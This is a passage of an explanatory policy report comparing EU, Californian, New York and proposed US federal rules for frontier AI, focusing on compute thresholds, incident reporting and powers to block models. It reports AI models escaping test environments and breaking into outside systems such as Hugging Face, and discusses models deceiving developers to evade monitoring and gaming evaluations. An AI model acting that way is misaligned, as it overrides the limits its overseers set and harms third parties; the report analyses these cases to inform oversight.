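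The European Commission's strongest powers concern the market. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It can also request specific safeguards, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Neither power explicitly covers halting a training run, though an official might argue that a pause is a safeguard.

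A regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), also lets the Commission order interim measures that keep a model off the market in urgent cases, such as a threat of serious harm to health. The Commission needs prima facie evidence that the company has broken the AI Act. A developer that tested conscientiously but missed an ability may not have broken it, so the Commission may be unable to use this power against that developer.

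If the model became able to break into corporate networks in June, after the last light check and before the full evaluation in August, staff would use it for two months without knowing it had this ability, and the Commission would know only that the model existed. If the August evaluation revealed the ability, the company would have to add safeguards or hold back the release, and it would make that decision itself. If the evaluation missed it, the model would go on sale on September 1, because the Commission's silence has no legal effect. A recall could still work for a model on the company's own servers, but not for published weights.

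### Models that never reached the market

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in that middle period, with models that companies were still testing. The AI Act may not fully apply to them. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, both from its scope and from its definition of a general-purpose model. One of these exclusions does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that wording doesn't clearly fit a test that reaches the real world by accident.

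The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Article 55 supports this reading because it mentions risks from development. So does Article 52, which requires notice as soon as a company knows that a model will meet the threshold. Such early notice would be of little use if every duty that followed it began only at release.

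But the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing something on the market. He thinks experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. The Commission has the better argument for a model on its way to release, but its argument is weaker for a model that a company never intends to sell. This is because a recital (an explanatory passage) says the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

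A company could therefore keep its most capable model for its own AI research and argue that the rules do not cover it. Officials could reply that research with the model is essential to the company's later products, or that a break-in affects people's rights. The courts have not settled the question, and under the current wording a model could do a lot of internal work before they do.

### Enforcement since August 2026

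The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists the Commission's new powers: it can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

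Under the July regulation, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also ask the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This is useful because a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal for internal models because outsiders may not know they exist.

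On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had broken into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic of the requests was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

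Another incident showed a weakness in self-reporting. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required. At the time, the Commission could not fine anyone for failing to report. Even when fines are available, the authority learns of an incident inside a company only if the company or an employee reports it, or if the damage becomes visible elsewhere.

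Staffing is a further limit. Agence Europe reported in 2026, before the powers took effect, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, did not change the core of this system. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every amendment and shows none in the articles on the threshold, notification, requests for information or recall. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new law postpones the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies.

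### The case for counting operations

The AI Act uses compute roughly as Heim and Koessler advise, as a first filter that can be applied before training begins. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, similarly proposes using a threshold to decide which models deserve closer attention and making the strictest duties depend on further evidence.

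Cost is another advantage. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a large training run. Reaching 10^25 operations then takes

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours,

or about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A university group or a small start-up rarely spends that much on one model, so the threshold spares most developers without any need for an exemption. Like the tonnage bands in chemical law, it puts the heaviest duties on those who can best afford them.

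Large runs are also hard to hide, because they need many chips, a lot of electricity and usually a cloud provider that keeps records. This argument for the threshold was stronger when lawmakers chose the number. Seven million chip-hours now means about 3,200 H100s running for three months, which is a modest cluster for a large AI company, though a run a hundred times larger is still very hard to hide.

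A compute threshold is particularly useful against abrupt capabilities because nobody has to predict them for the duties to apply. A dangerous ability that depends on scale will probably appear first in one of the largest models, and those are far above the threshold. A trigger based on test results would work only if someone had written the right test.

### What the count misses

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker's examples include small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released the year before and has more than twenty times as many.

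A common estimate makes the gap easy to calculate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens give about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as many.

Better methods can produce a model near the frontier with less compute than the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the AI Act's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. The Act could still have covered R1 on the basis of its abilities, but the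 compute threshold would not have required DeepSeek to notify anyone.

The same thing happens to every ability over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that first takes C operations falls below the line after

ln(C ÷ 10^25) ÷ ln 3 years.

That is about two years for an ability that first appears at 10^26 operations and about four years for one that first appears at 10^27. The threshold therefore covers the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but not the many developers that reach it later.

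The Act's other test does not reliably catch smaller models that later gain the same dangerous abilities, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. Suppose one model can help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026, and a small model can do the same in 2029. The small model is just as dangerous, but by then it may be so far behind the frontier that, under a literal reading, it lacks "high-impact capabilities". A law aimed at a specific danger needs at least one standard that does not rise as the best models improve.

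Another problem, raised by Caputo (2025) in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, is that much of the law assumes progress comes from ever larger pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from general text. Companies now also make models more capable by using more inference compute on each answer, and this compute does not count toward the threshold.

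The Act partly avoids this because it counts cumulative training compute, including the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. The total excludes inference compute. The Code lets companies use inference compute as a trigger point, but that doesn't help with a model that never reached the threshold.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. DeepSeek trained a series of small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The extra training took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original models. Under the Commission's guidelines, which take a model's origin into account, a small version of a larger general-purpose model can still count as general-purpose. This approach works best when one company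 makes both models. A company that copies a rival's model through its public service doesn't know how much compute the rival used and has little reason to find out.

The threshold also covers a growing number of models that no longer stand out. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the count grows exponentially at a steady rate from 30 to that range, it will reach roughly 50 to 80 by the end of 2026, which is more than one model for each of the AI Office's 40 safety staff.

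The largest training runs have meanwhile grown far beyond the threshold. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. If the largest runs have grown fourfold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, they now use about 3.5 × 10^27, or 350 times the threshold. A model trained at the threshold today is similar in scale to the best models of several years ago, though better methods make it more capable.

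The growing number of ordinary models is a reason to raise the threshold, while efficiency and distillation are reasons to lower it. A single number cannot address both objections, so Hooker's criticism is strongest where compute alone decides whether a developer has any duties. It is much weaker against a duty to notify, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses only a few days to paperwork. The testing and security duties are more burdensome, so developers should be able to rebut the presumption more often than the word "exceptionally" suggests.

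### Other triggers

One alternative is a threshold set relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning considered a rule for every model within a factor of ten of that run, and forecast that it would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year. The AI Office could examine that many in some depth. But a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they usually keep secret, so the Office would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold. The rule would also stop covering older models just as more people became able to build them.

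Hooker suggests combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. The AI Act's criteria for designation already resemble such an index, since they include test results, user numbers and access to tools as well as compute. They let the Commission designate a small model that scores well or has millions of users. But the Commission must designate each model individually, and officials must first notice it. If developers had to notify the Commission whenever a model met any two of several criteria, they would be responsible for identifying such models.

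Triggers based purely on capability would follow the danger most closely. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, is working on how to classify these models, and Article 51 already lets the Commission add benchmarks to the law. But a duty that depended on a benchmark could not begin at the planning stage, and it would give developers a reason to test poorly, since a model with a low enough score would escape the rules. Capability tests are better suited to choosing safeguards later.

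In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models, with a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties covering everything it does, including small models, distillation and internal use, and it could not avoid them by keeping a model off the market. If an ability appeared abruptly between two of its training runs, the authority would already be supervising the company. The rule would not cover a small company that copied the same ability cheaply a year later, so the law would still need to require developers of any size to report dangerous abilities.

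## American reporting laws: disclosure without permission

American lawmakers have mostly required AI developers to disclose information, while leaving them to decide whether to train or release a model. President Biden took this approach in a 2023 executive order, and California, New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. California's law took effect in January 2026. That year, an AI model broke into another company's systems, but the incident did not trigger the law's reporting requirement.

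### The federal order of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee for a federal licensing agency, mandatory safety tests and independent audits, as Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going* recounts. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed that October, required much less. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to supply information for national defence. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations did not need the government's consent, but it had to tell the government about the run, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests.

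Like the EU's duty to notify, this gave officials notice at the planning stage, but the system had little time to work. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The first to do so, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order on January 20.

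### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes two main requirements: developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and they would have had a legal duty to take reasonable care. The state's attorney general could have sued them for damages if they failed in that duty. The bill barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but developers would have judged that risk themselves and would not have needed a permit. A court might have reviewed their judgment later.

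Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on empirical study of how AI systems were developing.

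The objection about size had some merit. That same month OpenAI released early versions of its o1 reasoning models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered the smaller one, o1-mini. But this is a reason to cover more models rather than leave the largest ones without a rule. The demand that rules be based on empirical evidence is also hard to meet when a capability appears abruptly.

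After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. One draft would have required yearly audits by outside firms starting in 2030, giving the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final act does not include this requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

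### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

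The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The word "foreseeable" is a weakness, because a company could argue that nobody could have foreseen an ability that appeared without warning.

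A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from internal deployment. The developer chooses the thresholds and the protections. It must review the framework every year, and it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days of the change.

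A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. For models in internal use, large developers send confidential summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets.

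All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Large developers that break these rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under that section if they fail to.

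The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. But the department can only recommend changes. The legislature must pass a new act to change the 10^26 threshold, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act.

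### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York then amended it to follow California, and both laws now centre on published frameworks and incident reports, an approach the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "trust but verify".

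| | Compute threshold | Main approach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Published safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | The same; the amendments dropped a $100 million cost floor and the coverage of distilled models | The same | Expected to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
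| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Enacted in 2026 |

New York gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Count*. But the state gave up a useful protection when it dropped distilled models from its law, because training a distilled model can itself take far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Critics of RAISE disagree about whether it requires too much or too little. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists it among the ten worst state AI policies, even though it no longer bans any release. The laws' future also depends on the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed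 that Congress write the three states' rules into federal law and then override the state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Suppose a large developer in California starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on February 1. It sends its quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services on March 31. On April 10 a test of the partly trained model shows that it can break into corporate networks without human help, which it could not do a month earlier. Training ends in May, and the company's researchers start using the model on June 1. The company has no plans to release it.

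SB 53 does not require notice on February 1, although Biden's order would have. It also does not require a report on April 10, because a dangerous ability is not in itself a critical safety incident. On June 1 the company must do whatever it promised in its own framework to do before extensive internal use. The Office first hears of the ability in the summary due on June 30, 81 days after the discovery. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule and the state had accepted it as reasonable, the wait would be 173 days. The public may never learn of the ability, because the company has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others.

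The summaries cover only assessments the company has made. If the April test had missed the ability, the company would have had nothing to report. It would be in violation if it skipped a test it had promised in its framework, but not if it ran an honest test that missed the ability.

Now suppose that on July 10 the model escapes its test environment, breaks into another company and does $5 million in damage. Nobody is hurt. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and this break-in probably fits none of them:

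- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

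If the model had deceived the company in that last way during its escape, the company would have until July 25 to report it. The Office would then review the report and could pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The attorney general could sue if the company had reported late, lied or violated its own framework. But SB 53 does not give the state power to stop the training, restrict the internal use, order a test or forbid a release.

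After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. The threshold is especially odd for stolen weights, because under the law's definitions a developer would not have to report the theft of even the most dangerous model until somebody was injured.

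Employees could fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. A researcher who uses the model every day and notices a new ability might not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect researchers who report lawbreaking.

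### The case for disclosure

Disclosure is a small burden when a model turns out to be harmless. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that the world will have over 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. If two of 200 were dangerous and a licensing authority held every model for three months, the delays to the 198 harmless ones would total almost 50 years. A reporting law would require some paperwork from their developers, much of which the larger companies were already producing voluntarily. It would also show lawmakers how companies test their models, which lawmakers would need to know before writing a stricter rule.

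A false alarm also has minor consequences under a reporting law. Under SB 53, a worrying test result leads only to a confidential summary, so a company has less reason to avoid tests that might produce such a result.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy should favour resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over attempts to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Malicious requests to a model often look like legitimate ones. A salesperson and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email, for example, so the better defence is an email filter that catches fraud whoever wrote it. Efforts to restrict powerful models also concentrate them in a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection because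 these help society notice problems and adapt.

Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, similarly argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at frontier developers, who cannot do the job alone. This approach has an advantage when capabilities appear abruptly. A hospital with good backups and well-separated networks can survive an attack by a model whose abilities nobody predicted, whether or not the model had crossed a compute threshold.

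### When harm comes before the response

A report prevents harm only if people have time to act on it:

time until the report + time to respond < time until the harm.

Under SB 53's standard schedule, the first term can be up to three months. If a software company then needs a month to fix a flaw and its customers need two more to install the fix, attackers could have half a year to exploit it. Developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen would take even longer. Resilience therefore works better against hacking, where defenders can often repair the damage, than against biological weapons.

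Resilience also requires information to reach the people who must defend against these risks. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. It lets officials forward incident reports to certain agencies, but not to the hospitals, banks and software maintainers that would have to defend themselves. The Office must anonymise its annual public report. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but defenders will have little to work with unless an agency warns them by another route.

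Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, because organisations take years to adopt new technology even when it improves fast. That is plausible for most economic effects, but developers were still testing the models that broke into outside systems in 2026, so the harm did not depend on anyone else adopting them.

Reporting can still be useful, but these objections suggest a different trigger. A law could require a company to give notice within 72 hours of discovering that any of its models, released or not, has crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. In the example, the Office would have known by April 13, seven weeks before the researchers began using the model, instead of June 30, though it would still need the power to act on the notice.

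### Duties that follow the company

SB 53 covers companies based on a count of operations, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace with a spending trigger. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced general-purpose AI research. Lawmakers would still have to choose a number, but they would not have to guess at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Companies' budgets also change more slowly than training methods do.

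They compare AI developers with banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next, so drug law can deal with one product at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. An AI developer can similarly turn a safe model into a risky one by giving it new tools or weakening its security.

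Some dangers also involve several models. In one example, a company has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but together they could be dangerous. A rule that applied to the whole company would cover the combination.

Under the proposal, a company could have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using. Between those disclosures, it might also have to report major decisions that could greatly increase capability or create a substantial risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated system counted as a "new model". The developer in the earlier example would probably have had to report its plan for internal use, but it would still have needed to find the ability first.

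A spending test would also cover a company that SB 53 largely misses. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. Its revenue is below $500 million, so it does not have to publish a safety framework or send the state any summaries of internal risk, even if it has the most capable model in the world. A company that keeps its model for its own research is especially likely to be in this position.

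One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. They admit that they lack a very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to small developers, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of the most advanced models. Such resilience would complement entity-based regulation by preparing for the spread of dangerous abilities, while regulators watch the companies likely to reach them first.

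### The first year

Two reports in late 2026 judged disclosure a sound beginning. One of them, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. It also credits such laws with holding developers to their safety commitments, but they do so only while the commitments last. Under SB 53, a company could withdraw a promise like Anthropic's former pledge to pause, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

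*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It reports that previously hypothetical risks were documented during the law's first year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

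Official figures on incidents reported under SB 53 were not due until January 2027, so much of the early evidence concerns what the law missed. The Hugging Face case suggests that SB 53's definition of an incident is too narrow to capture the evidence that justifies the law's approach. The law mostly leaves companies free not to report near misses, which give warning without harming anyone.

California has begun to move beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state itself set baseline safety standards and require independent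 testing during training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

Independent testing during training could have found the ability in the example before June, and a shutdown order could have stopped the model after its escape if someone had told the state in time. Both measures are still recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

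## Bills in Congress that would let the government block a model

In December 2026, the US federal government relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies. Three bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would each let officials stop a dangerous model. The bills differ in who tests models and in what happens when officials have no evidence of danger, which is usually the case before a capability appears abruptly.

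### Federal practice in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that these include independent audits and protections against models accidentally getting into systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot compel a company to notify anyone, wait or obtain permission before a release.

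The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked the official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The group later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company could meet that deadline by hiring auditors, even if they had not yet examined a model.

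Officials also review new frontier models under an earlier executive order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that a formal approval requirement would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Both descriptions can be true if companies wait for a clearance that no statute requires. Such an arrangement is weak because it depends on companies' cooperation, and a later administration could stop asking for it.

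### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In November Trahan released a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that the revision also adds a new kind of catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own.

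Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with current sponsors from both parties.

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and leave stronger state laws in place. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' description of the bills.

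| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can also block a model |
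| Likely result if officials do nothing | The release goes ahead | The model stays unreleased | The release goes ahead if the model has met the standards |

The last row follows from each bill's structure. MONITOR would replace notice with approval, as American drug law did in 1962. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to find a reason before it could act.

In September, a coalition of consumer, technology and AI safety groups had asked senators for something close to SAFE. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. SAFE covers both kinds of deployment, while MONITOR's approval, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies to release.

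Under the definition in FRONTIER's July text, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a licensed verification organisation assesses whether a "very large frontier developer" has an adequate safety framework, governance and risk monitoring. Because this is largely a review of the company, an assessor could reasonably approve its procedures in March and not know that its newest model had learned to break into networks in April. The advantage is that an assessor can object to a company that tests too rarely without having to guess which ability will appear next. The text also defines spending on AI development, from training to security, which suggests the sponsors wanted to measure companies partly by their budgets, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed.

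The July version also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than California's law. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, with no mention of death or injury. This definition would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

A critical essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the July bill sets up the office that would implement it in a single line of its definitions. That office would have to write the minimum requirements for company frameworks, license the verification organisations and decide what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. The last task matters for abrupt capabilities because, if the office defined that term too narrowly, a developer could give an old model new tools, and with them a dangerous ability, without having to assess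 it again.

Suppose all three bills are fully in force, and a company starts using a new model internally on June 1, with release planned for September 1. In July its engineers connect the model to new software tools, and it becomes able to attack corporate networks. SAFE's evaluators would have tested the model before June 1 and found nothing. They would test it again before release, and because they work inside the company, they might notice the change in July. Under MONITOR, testers should find the ability during the release review if they look for it. Under FRONTIER, officials would depend on the next assessment or a report from the company. In each case, staff could use the model for several weeks before anyone in government knew what it could do, though SAFE is the most likely to shorten that period.

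### Limiting the rate of growth

SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would let it ban fully automated AI research.

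Training compute is the easiest input to limit. If a company may increase it by at most a factor of G a year, and its last model used C₁ operations, it must wait at least

t = ln(C₂ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln G years

before it trains a model with C₂ operations. Under a fourfold annual limit, a company could double its training compute after six months or increase it tenfold after 20. Officials could check this from chip and cloud records before a run began.

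Such a limit would not cover gains from better methods. If those gains multiply effective compute by three each year, a company that obeys a fourfold annual limit on growth in training compute still increases its effective compute 12-fold. If AI doubles the pace of research, methods contribute a factor of nine and the total rises to 36-fold. To bring the total back to 12-fold, CAISI would have to limit growth in training compute to about 33% a year.

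CAISI could therefore try to limit the research itself. In Cotra's formula for research at Anthropic, improvement depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. If AI agents quadrupled the labour, Anthropic would have to cut that computing power to a quarter to keep progress at its old pace. Outsiders could not easily measure either one. SAFE's evaluators might be able to, since they would work inside the company and could ask for its logs.

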